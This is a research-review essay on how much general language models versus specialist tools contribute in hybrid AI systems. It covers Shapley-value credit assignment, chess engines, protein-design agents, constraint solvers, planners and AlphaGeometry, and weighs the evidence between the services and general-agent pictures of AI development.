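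Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, notes that only this rule has all four of these properties. The credits add up to the total gain. Parts that always contribute equally get equal credit, and a part that never changes anything gets none. If the score is the sum of two separate scores, each part's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. These requirements are reasonable, but equal treatment leads to the even split of the 88 points, regardless of how hard each part would be to replace. The short program that reads English would earn nearly as much credit as the language model.

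The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so eight tools require 256 runs for every question. Horovicz tests about half of the combinations and estimates the rest. Her method keeps the language model fixed and divides credit only among the tools, so it doesn't have to consider what a calculator would do without a model. With six tools available, the calculator received an average credit of 0.45 on mathematical questions, and a stock-price tool received 0.55 on financial ones. However, the method scores each answer by its similarity to the one the agent gives with all its tools. That answer may be wrong, so a tool that reliably misled the agent would receive a lot of credit.

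### Two studies that tested every combination

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026), a data scientist at Amazon, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers commonly add to agents: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was old by late 2026. Liu ran each combination on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

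Tool use had by far the largest Shapley value on both tests. On HotpotQA, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer, its value was +0.177. Planning had a value of −0.029, so on average it made the agent worse. On GSM8K, the values were +0.194 for tool use and −0.057 for planning. The best agent on GSM8K combined tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, and answered 43 of the 100 questions correctly. The agent with all five components answered 24 correctly.

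The GSM8K result comes from a single run of each combination. Liu repeated 16 of the HotpotQA combinations ten times, and in those runs tool use alone did best, averaging 0.233 against 0.177 for all five components together. The drop in score from adding components seems to depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398.

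A single number per component also leaves out how the components affect one another. On HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning lowered the score by about 0.07 in a system with only tool use, but raised it by 0.09 in a system with tool use, planning and reflection. These differences come from single runs, but they illustrate how a component that helps in one system and hurts in another can have an average effect close to zero.

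The credit for tool use has a more serious problem. The text that gave the model its tools also told it how to submit a final answer, and combinations without that text had no submission command. So part of the +0.177 is credit for being able to submit an answer. As in the chess example, the task setup gave one component a job that any other component could have done.

Yang and colleagues avoided empty slots by swapping one model for another. Their benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, each run by a language model. They began with Llama3-8B in all four modules, then substituted a test model in every possible combination, 16 in all. They did this for nine test models on more than 1,500 tasks, including shopping, mathematics, theorem proving and operating a computer through typed commands.

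The module that mattered most depended on the task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the default model in theorem proving, success rose by 80 percentage points, and the action module, which carries out the proof steps, accounted for 66 of them. In the operating-system tasks, success rose by 60 points, and the reasoning module accounted for 46. Improving one module alone could also lower success. On algebra problems, the default agent succeeded 21.6 per cent of the time, but only 18.4 per cent when Claude handled the planning alone. When Claude handled both planning and action, the agent succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time.

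Yang and colleagues also repeated one set of tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default. The credits changed, as they must when the starting point changes, but 92 per cent of pairs of test models kept their order in reasoning and 86 per cent did in action. Only 58 per cent did in reflection, which is not much better than chance.

CapaBench has the more careful design, but it divides credit among language models. The theorem-proving agents had proof assistants in all 16 combinations, so the results cannot show how much a proof assistant contributes. Liu's study varies access to tools, but the tools on HotpotQA are search functions, which are quite different from a chess engine or a trained prover. Neither study can settle whether capable general models need specialists.

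### From credit to evidence

Even a perfect division of credit would not settle which picture is right. Suppose careful tests credited the chess engine with 93 of the 98 points. Supporters of both pictures already expect an engine to improve a language model's moves, so the result should not change anyone's mind. If a large credit for the tool did count in favour of services, translating the positions into English would turn the same hybrid into evidence for general agents.

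The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one picture over the other. It is the probability of the result if the services picture is right, divided by its probability if the general-agent picture is right. Multiplying the prior odds of the services picture by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio above 1 favours services.

Drexler and Gwern both expected strong hybrids, so the mere fact that such systems exist barely favours the services picture or the general-agent picture. To use invented numbers, if the probability of seeing strong hybrids by 2026 was 0.99 under the services picture and 0.90 under the general-agent picture, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. Someone who began at 50 per cent for services should then move to about 52 per cent.

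More examples do not help much, because they are not independent. Anyone who has seen nine hybrids should expect a tenth under either picture. If ten results were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, their combined ratio would be about 2.6.

Other results could have a likelihood ratio much further from 1. Suppose that a specialist keeps its full lead over general models on a fixed set of problems, at equal cost, through three generations of general models. The probability of that result is perhaps 0.6 if Drexler is right about diminishing returns, and perhaps 0.2 if Shah is right that integrated systems will overtake structured ones. The ratio is then 3, which would raise a 50 per cent credence in Drexler's view to 75 per cent. If the lead shrinks instead, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio is ½, and the same credence falls to 33 per cent.

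These numbers are also invented, and people who know the debate well could choose others. Shah's forecast has no dates, so it allows for almost any outcome, and no particular outcome can be strong evidence for or against it. The 0.2 could therefore reasonably be higher, which would bring the ratio closer to 1.

### What can spoil a comparison

Another weakness of many published comparisons is that something other than the tool could explain the result. The more plausible this alternative explanation is, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1, because the result could then have occurred whichever picture was right.

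The systems being compared often use different base models, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools contribute. In Liu's study, moving the tool-only agent from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its HotpotQA score from 0.284 to 0.396 on the same questions. That gain is several times the credit assigned to any component except tool use. A new hybrid built on this year's model will therefore often beat last year's agent even if its tool contributes nothing. *ProofEvolve* controls for this by running three proof-search systems on Claude Opus 4.8. Their average success rates over three benchmarks were 57.8, 50.5 and 45.9 per cent, and differences in base model cannot explain those gaps.

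Choosing problems according to which systems solved them can also distort a comparison. *h1* (2026) compares the cost of a new prover with that of two versions of AlphaProof Nexus on five problems that all three systems had solved. It leaves out a sixth, on which every attempt by the new prover ran into time limits in Lean. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) likewise compares costs only on problems that both systems in each pair had solved. This is a fair way to compare the cost of proofs that both systems can produce, but it can mislead readers about which system is more capable. If system A solves ten easy problems for $1 each, and system B solves the same ten for $2 each and another forty for $20 each, the comparison shows that A costs half as much but omits the forty problems that only B solved.

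Announcements of solved problems are even more selective. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies and researchers announce successes but not failures, and often do not disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost, the human assistance or how much of the solution was already in the literature. If a laboratory tries a hybrid on a thousand problems and announces only the five it solves, readers cannot calculate the hybrid's success rate or compare it with that of a model working alone.

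Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these problems. Bloom, who runs a website that collects the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Every AI system gets the same harness, no human guidance and up to $300 per problem, and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Of the five systems in the first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent) and the rest solved none. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that publishes the benchmark, has since listed 17 of the 68 as solved. That list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and the number of attempts and the budget are known only for the benchmark runs.

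Unreported human help is the hardest problem to detect. Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on packing circles into a square. With its standard prompt, which includes expert hints such as placing larger circles near the centre, it reached its developers' best known result in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. Researchers who compared a system given such hints with one given only the problem would credit the first system with its designers' knowledge of geometry.

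People can help even more by choosing how to set up the problem. On another of the nine problems, every method improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The reformulation, which came from the researchers and not from a language model or search program, improved the bound far more than the choice of search method did.

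People contributed significantly to many of the mathematical results cited in this debate. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries in a public record of AI work on Erdős problems through June 2026. They found 57 problems with AI results that involved little human help and had no comparable earlier literature, and 116 on which contributors described the human part as significant. The contributors assign these labels themselves, and they may not count some of their own work as help, such as a week spent finding the right formulation.

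## What does a language model add to a chess engine or a protein model?

Chess engines play far better than general models, so a language model that calls one can hardly improve the engine's moves. It could instead help by understanding the request, choosing which tool to run or explaining the result. Models that predict protein structure are also much better at that task than general models, but they learned from laboratory measurements, which may make them harder to replace.

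### How well general models play alone

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 per cent. Each rating list has its own zero point and its own pool of players, so the difference between ratings from two lists is meaningless.

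*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models had no engine, but they could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. Only models trained to reason before answering scored above 50 per cent. The others won 0.7 per cent of their games on average and forfeited 71.9 per cent by failing to produce a valid action. The strongest models then played an engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, set to low reasoning effort, rated about 758 on a scale based on chess.com ratings, slightly above the average player there.

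General models have improved greatly since o3. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model receives the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and loses the game after four invalid attempts at one move. When models available in February 2026 played each other, two of the weakest regularly made more than five invalid attempts per game, mostly after the opening.

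*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives newer ratings from the same platform, published in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led the 39 models with 1648, and o3 had 931. The formula gives Carbon an expected score of about 98 per cent against o3. The weakest model in the pool always has a rating of zero, so o3's rating differs from the 1009 it had in February, when the pool was smaller.

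Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, used 32 games per model to estimate ratings on the scale of the chess website Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess is 2730. At those ratings, Gemini would score about 5 per cent of the points against the grandmaster.

Stockfish plays at a superhuman level. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating on an engine ranking list as 3652 on 19 April 2026.

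| Player | Rating | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low effort) | 758 | chess.com, estimated through an engine | Kolasani and colleagues, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | Lichess, estimated through engines | Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | Lichess, estimated through engines | Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 |
| o3 | 931 | Game Arena, weakest of 39 models at 0 | Plomecka and colleagues, November 2026 |
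| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | Game Arena | Plomecka and colleagues, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | Game Arena | Plomecka and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | Game Arena | Plomecka and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Stockfish | 3652 | Computer Chess Rating Lists, 40/15 | *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, April 2026 |

These results partly support both sides of the dispute about replacement. Shah predicted that general systems would gain on specialists at any fixed task, and in chess they are improving quickly. But after several generations of general models, the specialist is still well ahead and much cheaper to run. Gemini 4 Carbon used about 16,000 tokens per move, costing 16 cents, while an engine can choose a strong move in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Even a general model that equalled Stockfish could therefore save time and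 money by calling it.

### An engine that checks the model's moves

In the hybrids described so far, the engine usually supplies the move. In May 2026, Tang tested the reverse in *Generalization or Memorization?*, with a language model proposing moves and an engine checking them. The model was RedPajama 3B, a small general model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The test used 300 puzzles in which one side can force checkmate within one, two or three moves. In each of their 600 positions, the model had to find a move that brought mate one step closer.

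RedPajama found such a move in 1.2 per cent of positions with one try, and in 2.0 per cent with ten tries and no feedback. With up to ten tries and feedback after each failure, it found one in 21.2 per cent. It produced a legal move in 19.3 per cent of positions with one try and in 95.3 per cent with feedback.

The feedback contained much of the answer. If the model proposed an illegal move, the reply listed every legal one. If it proposed a legal move that did not bring mate closer, the reply gave the number of moves to mate and listed the other legal moves. After the first rejection, the model could copy a move from the list without knowing how the pieces move. Each rejection also ruled out one more candidate. The engine could reject a move only because it had already computed the forced mate.

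Tang prints two of these replies, one listing 50 moves and the other 32. If exactly one listed move were right and RedPajama used its nine remaining tries to pick different moves at random, it would find the right one 9/50 = 18 per cent of the time with the longer list and 9/32 = 28 per cent with the shorter. The measured 21.2 per cent falls between these figures. Two lists are too few to establish an average, and RedPajama may have repeated moves, in which case its choices were somewhat better than random. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect from a model that can copy moves from a list but has no chess skill. A program that chose at random from the same lists would be a suitable control.

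In another of Tang's conditions, the prompt included the number of moves to mate before the first try, but no list. RedPajama found the right move in 0.5 per cent of positions, no better than without the hint, so the improvement with feedback probably came from the lists and the rejections.

The same feedback was much less useful to ChessGPT-Base, a version of RedPajama trained further on chess material. It found the right move in 27.9 per cent of positions with one try, 33.8 per cent with feedback and 58.7 per cent with ten unaided tries. A model that knows some chess apparently does better by sampling moves unaided than by reading a growing record of rejected moves. But a user would still need an engine to identify the right move among the ten tries.

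The engine alone found the right move in 99.5 per cent of positions. KinGPT, a specialist that Tang trained only on positions paired with their best moves, found it in 84.6 per cent with one try, despite having less than a hundredth as many parameters as RedPajama. Tang concludes that pairing a general model with a checker is more flexible than training a model on chess. That may hold in fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. But a chess engine judges a move by searching for the best replies to it, which is nearly the same work as finding a move, so there is little reason to have a weaker model suggest moves first.

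### Choosing among chess specialists

A language model can also be useful by choosing which specialist to consult. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 four chess tools, tuned for the opening, the middlegame, the endgame and the late endgame. On each turn GPT-5 picked a tool and that tool supplied the move, so any change in results came from GPT-5's choice of tools.

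Without descriptions of the tools, GPT-5 picked the best one 23.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from choosing randomly among four, and achieved a rating of 728. With accurate descriptions, it picked the best tool 64.4 per cent of the time and reached 1411. The tools were identical in both conditions, so the 683-point gain came from better choices.

Hallinan and colleagues also tested whether a model could discover the differences from experience. In their method, TOOLOBSERVER, the model plays a set of practice games. A second model reads the records in batches, along with how well the first one did, and writes a description of each tool. It then merges the descriptions from different batches, keeping the points that appear in several of them. The cycle then repeats. With these descriptions, GPT-5 chose the best tool 40.1 per cent of the time and reached 1020. This improvement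 was 43 per cent of the one it made with accurate descriptions.

In a second version, the tools were three copies of Stockfish limited to ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. With accurate descriptions, GPT-5 chose the strongest every time and reached 2341, but a one-line program could do the same. Without descriptions it reached 1572, and TOOLOBSERVER raised this only to 1756. An older method, which tests each tool separately before writing its description, described the strongest engine poorly, so GPT-5 almost always picked the second strongest, whose description was clearer.

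Choosing well is therefore a real contribution, but it depends heavily on information about the tools. In the condition with the best results, that information came from the people who had configured the engines. Drexler's scheme for matching requests to services also requires someone or something to find out what each service does well. The experiment also makes choosing look more important than it usually is in chess, because Hallinan and colleagues deliberately weakened or specialized every engine. Choosing matters most in fields where no tool is best at everything, whereas a chess player with an unrestricted copy of Stockfish would use it on every move.

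Even when a coordinator matters, it doesn't have to be a general model. You can tell a chess opening from an endgame mostly by counting moves and pieces, so a short conventional program might do it better than GPT-5, which chose wrongly about a third of the time when given full descriptions.

### Does the engine do everything?

If the user only wants the best move, the engine does nearly everything. The model does best to copy the engine's move, because any other move will usually be worse. The model can still get credit for interpreting a request in plain English, as in the earlier Shapley example, but a short program could do much of that.

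The objection is weaker if the user wants to understand the move. A beginner may not see from an engine's scores and lines why a knight capture loses. A good chess coach explains the best moves as well as naming them.

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN for this purpose. It connects SmolLM3, a general language model with about 3 billion parameters, to the neural network of the chess engine Lc0, without Lc0's search. New layers let the language model read the network's internal state while it writes. The researchers first trained these layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. Seven more rounds of training followed. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions that would follow its main candidate moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to filter out merged explanations that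 led to worse moves, then trained QUEEN on the rest.

The language model in QUEEN needed both the specialist network and training in how to read it. An early version had a rating of 1782. When the researchers replaced the network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the rating fell to 514, which they also give for a model that lost all 32 of its games. The rating was also 514 when they kept the network but skipped the training on board questions.

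The finished system reached a rating of 2697, nearly 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro but still below the Lc0 network inside it. Judged by moves alone, adding the language model made the engine worse. QUEEN differed from the network's first choice in 53.8 per cent of a set of 1,000 positions, but the researchers chose positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, where choosing one over another makes little difference. The result suggests that QUEEN does not simply copy the network, but it gives no reason to think that the language model finds good moves that the network misses.

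The better general models seem to explain chess moves better than QUEEN does, although they choose worse ones. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from several systems on a scale from 1 to 5. For considering the right alternatives, QUEEN scored 3.51, the same as Sol. For using chess concepts correctly and avoiding invented facts, it scored 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini and 3.61 for Sol. Sol may have favoured its own style, but it also rated Gemini well above QUEEN on this second measure.

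An explanation can be wrong even when the recommended move is sound. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move was free of serious mistakes 91.6 per cent of the time, but its whole predicted line only 68.8 per cent. In more than a fifth of the puzzles, it gave a sound move followed by a flawed line. Gemini's figures were 82.5 and 66.9 per cent, so QUEEN's advantage was much smaller for the line than for the move. Calling a full engine would fix the line, because engines return lines as well as moves. The model would still have to describe correctly what the line achieves, which the engine does not check.

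In chess, the source of competence fits the services picture well. The engine supplies the playing strength, and the general model reads, selects and explains, which are all bounded jobs of the kind Drexler had in mind. This is only modest evidence for the services view, because Gwern's general agent would also call an engine and because general models are still improving at chess.

### Agents that use protein models

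Designing a protein leaves more decisions to a general model than choosing a chess move does. For example, in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave copies of GPT-4o different roles, such as immunologist and computational biologist, and had them plan a project in a series of meetings, with a human researcher setting the agenda. The aim was to find nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

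The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from scratch. They chose three specialist tools and wrote code to combine them. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, scored possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein. Rosetta, a program for modelling molecules, then used the predicted structure to estimate how tightly the two would bind.

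The researchers then tested 92 designs in the laboratory. More than 90 per cent could be produced in soluble form, but this is less impressive because all 92 were modified versions of nanobodies that already worked. Two designs are better evidence, because they bound to the newer JN.1 or KP.3 variants better than their starting points did, while still binding strongly to the original spike protein.

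These results do not show how much the agents contributed. GPT-4o chose the starting points, the tools and the way of combining their scores, but computational biologists routinely make such choices. The natural test would compare the agents with a fixed pipeline, written by a person, that uses the same three tools and sends the same number of designs to the laboratory. A second test would have GPT-4o propose mutations without the tools. Each test would need another round of laboratory work, whereas testing a chess hybrid without its engine takes a few hours of computing.

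### Why measured data matters

Protein models may be hard to replace partly because proteins are expensive to test. A general model that plays chess badly can have an engine score a thousand moves, but making and testing a thousand proteins costs much more. A general model that proposes proteins badly therefore needs a specialist that predicts well enough to choose which few to make.

Another reason is the specialist's training data. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine who has won, so a computer can generate as many correctly labelled games as it needs. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and surpassed the strongest engines with handwritten evaluations. If every chess engine disappeared, people or capable AI agents could build new ones from the rules.

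AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures that laboratories have worked out by experiment since the 1970s. Physics determines how a protein folds, but simulating folding accurately usually takes far too much computation to replace those measurements. A general model that has read every biology textbook still lacks most of the information in the archive, and more reasoning will not recover it.

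This argument supports the need for the data more than the need for a separate specialist. The Protein Data Bank is public, so an agent able to write and train its own specialist programs could download it and build a substitute for AlphaFold. A developer could also add protein data to the training of a general model, which might make a separate protein model unnecessary. But if a drug company has tested a million molecules against one protein and keeps the results private, an outside model cannot learn from them, however general it is. The company could sell access to a specialist trained on those results, as the services picture suggests, or license the data to the developer of a general model.

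## Who does the reasoning when a model hands a problem to a solver?

Timetabling problems and logic puzzles are usually written in English, which a solver cannot process. In the translate-then-solve method, a language model translates the problem into a form the solver accepts, and the solver searches for a solution. The model may also do some of the reasoning, because recent models often solve the problem themselves while translating it, and some problems are hard mainly because the English leaves information unstated.

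### From English to an answer

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Ann sits directly to the left of Bob, and Cy isn't in chair 1. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) use a very similar puzzle in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. The model writes a, b and c for the three people's chair numbers and gives the solver these constraints:

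- a, b and c are different whole numbers from 1 to 3
- b = a + 1
- c ≠ 1

The solver looks for values that satisfy every constraint. If a is 1, then b is 2 and Cy gets chair 3, which works. If a is 2, then b is 3 and Cy would need chair 1, which the last constraint rules out. If a is 3, Bob would need a fourth chair. The only solution seats Ann, Bob and Cy in that order, and the model states it in English.

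A solver can also count solutions. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) ask how many ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets in boxes of 4 and boxes of 6. With x boxes of 4 and y boxes of 6, the constraints are 4x + 6y = 50, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. Four pairs of whole numbers satisfy them: (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1).

The last two constraints aren't in the English question, because everyone knows that a factory can't fill a negative number of boxes. If the model leaves them out, infinitely many pairs with a negative number become solutions, such as x = 14 and y = −1, since 56 − 6 = 50. So even a short translation can require knowledge of the world, which the solver doesn't have.

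### How translation fails

In the seating puzzle, suppose the model reads "directly to the left of" as "somewhere to the left of" and writes a < b instead of b = a + 1. The solver may now seat Ann in chair 1, Cy in chair 2 and Bob in chair 3. This seating satisfies every constraint the solver received, but it doesn't solve the original puzzle. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that the same can happen with planners, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

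Sun and Meel try to reduce these mistakes through training. Their language model gets one point for a correct answer and another if its formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. The solver Z3 tests equivalence by looking for values that make one formula true and the other false. The second point matters because the training puzzles have yes-or-no answers, so a wrong formula can easily give the right answer. The test requires a correct reference formula, though. The training puzzles have one because a program generated them from formulas, but a user's new problem doesn't.

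Translation can also fail because the problem does not fit the solver's language. Most planners read PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which lists a task's objects and possible actions, and what each action requires and changes. Amonkar and colleagues mention a numerical condition in a block-stacking task that PDDL cannot express. The model has to convert the condition into facts that PDDL can express, which means making some of the decisions the planner would otherwise have made.

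Sometimes the solver's language can express the problem only at great length. "Every pair of the 200 cities has a road between them" is one sentence in English, but listing the roads takes 19,900 entries. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, found that models sometimes fail at such expansions. They got better results on complex problems by having the model write a program that generates the PDDL.

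Even when the solver finds a correct solution, a language model can miscopy it. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a text-based system in which one language model calls Z3 and another writes the answer to a logic puzzle. In two runs on a benchmark of 1,000 puzzles, the answering model miscopied a correct table from the solver 91 times in one run and 66 times in the other.

### The early systems

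The first systems of this kind for language models appeared in 2023. Logic-LM and SatLM translated logic problems into formal constraints and sent them to a solver in a single query. LLM+P, the planning pipeline mentioned earlier, used PDDL and the Fast Downward planner. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their common aim as replacing reasoning that the model would otherwise do internally.

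Subbarao Kambhampati proposed LLM-Modulo, which combines language models with other components in planning, based on the view that the models can't plan but can help planning, as the position paper's title puts it. That was a fair description of the models of the time. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine models with Fast Downward and found the models strong on simple tasks but inconsistent when a plan had to coordinate scarce resources.

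### When a solver still helps

A solver helps most when a problem states all its rules but allows a huge number of combinations. In a zebra puzzle, clues determine each house's owner, pet, colour and other features. Six houses with six features each allow 720⁶ arrangements, more than 10¹⁷. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) compared GPT-4o reasoning in words with GPT-4o writing a program for a constraint solver. Using the solver raised GPT-4o's score on zebra puzzles from 28.2 to 71.7 per cent, and on the hard ones from 8.9 to 62.1 per cent.

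The result reversed when GPT-4o had to show that a conclusion follows from ordinary statements. It scored 81.8 per cent when it reasoned in words but 27.4 per cent when it translated the statements into the logic language Prolog. The search was easy, but the argument often depended on a rule that the text left out, and the translation left it out too. Part of this drop may come from the prompt, which gave no worked example. On the zebra puzzles, one example raised GPT-4o's score with Prolog from 28.9 to 58.8 per cent.

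GPT-4o is an old model, and the advantage of using a solver looks less secure with other models. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested six models on four sets of realistic problems. In 15 of the 24 pairings of model and problem set, translating for a solver did worse than solving the problem directly. Both approaches got much worse as the problems grew, even though writing down more constraints should be far easier than searching through more combinations.

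The largest recent comparison is more favourable to tools. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 329 problems about graphs, number patterns, schedules and similar structures. For each problem, the model had to produce an object that met all the conditions or correctly state that none existed. The study tested the models both alone and with up to eight rounds of running Python, with SAT and SMT solvers installed.

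| Model | Alone (%) | With Python and solvers (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | +14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | +21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | +34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | −3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | +52.0 |

Pati and colleagues report an average gain of 28 points for six leading models, but the average over all 12 is about 20. The biggest gain went to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning. The tools supplied the search it lacked. Working alone, it was right about whether a solution existed 72.0 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 69.3 per cent it would have scored by always answering "yes".

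The solvers account for only part of the gain, however. In 60 per cent of its Python calls, Sonnet wrote plain loops that tried possibilities one by one, and Opus did so in 54 per cent. Grok called Z3 in 44 per cent of its calls. Nobody tested the models with Python but without the solvers, so the measured gain combines the effects of an ordinary interpreter and the solvers. Pati and colleagues also kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed, which may exaggerate the gain.

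Getting a program to work took several attempts. When Pati and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after four rounds instead of eight, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. This suggests that a system would miss much of the gain if it translated the problem and called the solver only once, as the 2023 systems did.

### Models that plan without a planner

General models have caught up fastest in planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight areas, such as stacking blocks and moving goods by truck. The models used no tools, and a program checked their plans. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a later revision, solved 245, while the best planning program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

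A model might do well because it recognizes familiar puzzles, so Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with random letters, which makes no difference to a planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its written reasoning showed that it still recognized four of the eight areas. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

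The totals don't show how much the results varied by area. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on tasks about planetary rovers Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 and Gemini solved 16. Using Gemini in the four areas where it led and Scorpion Maidu in the other four would have solved 279 tasks. We could choose that division only after seeing the scores, but it suggests that combining the two could still solve more tasks than using either alone.

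The planners also run on a single processor core, typically within seconds, and they keep a clear lead when the task requires the shortest possible plan. But within about two years, they lost most of their advantage over general models in finding valid plans of any length. This fits Shah's forecast that integrated systems would overtake structured ones on a fixed task. The results don't test translation into PDDL, since every task was already written in it.

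### The model solves the problem anyway

If a model can plan or solve puzzles alone, it may do the solver's work even when a solver is available. Amonkar and colleagues looked for this in the reasoning that three open-weight models wrote before producing a program. They tested the models on calendar scheduling, planning a day of meetings across a city, zebra puzzles and block stacking, and prompted them to leave the solving to the program.

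They mostly did not. In 85 per cent of 2,000 cases, the reasoning assigned, tested or ruled out values, which is like starting to translate the seating puzzle by trying Ann in chair 1. In 77 per cent, the reasoning contained a complete answer. This redundant solving took up 24 per cent of all reasoning tokens, and a warning in the prompt reduced it by only about a quarter.

Most programs searched for the answer again instead of using the one from the model's reasoning. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took some or all of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 of these just printed it. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover a printed answer. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32 per cent of the 84 programs that searched independently.

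Amonkar and colleagues tested whether the model's own solving was useful by hiding the values. The model saw "Person1" and "T1" in place of names and times, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The model could therefore describe the structure of the problem but could hardly solve it. On the two scheduling tasks, this removed 97 per cent of the redundant solving, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval, −0.5 to +5.9).

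So the program can do all the searching on these tasks without any loss, but the model could often have solved them without the program. When its reasoning reached a complete answer that the researchers could check, only 2 to 13 per cent of those answers were wrong, depending on the model. An ablation would therefore be misleading, because removing either the program or the model's own solving would make little difference. That difference should grow with the size of the problem. The model's redundant solving rose from 3,873 tokens on the smallest third of the meeting problems to 10,971 on the largest third.

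Half of the hidden-value runs used plain Python instead of Z3. In those runs a general model had to design the search itself, so it did all the reasoning about method and the computer only executed it. With Z3, specialists had designed the search years earlier.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses its language model in the middle of the search. People first write the problem in a special geometric language. A deduction engine then repeatedly derives new facts from those it already has, until it proves the goal or finds nothing new. One part of the engine applies geometric rules, and another combines equations about angles, ratios and distances.

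Many olympiad problems require adding a point to the diagram. For example, suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine derives nothing useful from this, so the language model proposes a new point, D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can prove that the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the language model and the engine take turns until they find a proof or reach a limit.

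Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained language model. If we score the language model alone at 0, because it only proposes points, the Shapley values are 19.5 problems for the engine and 5.5 for the language model.

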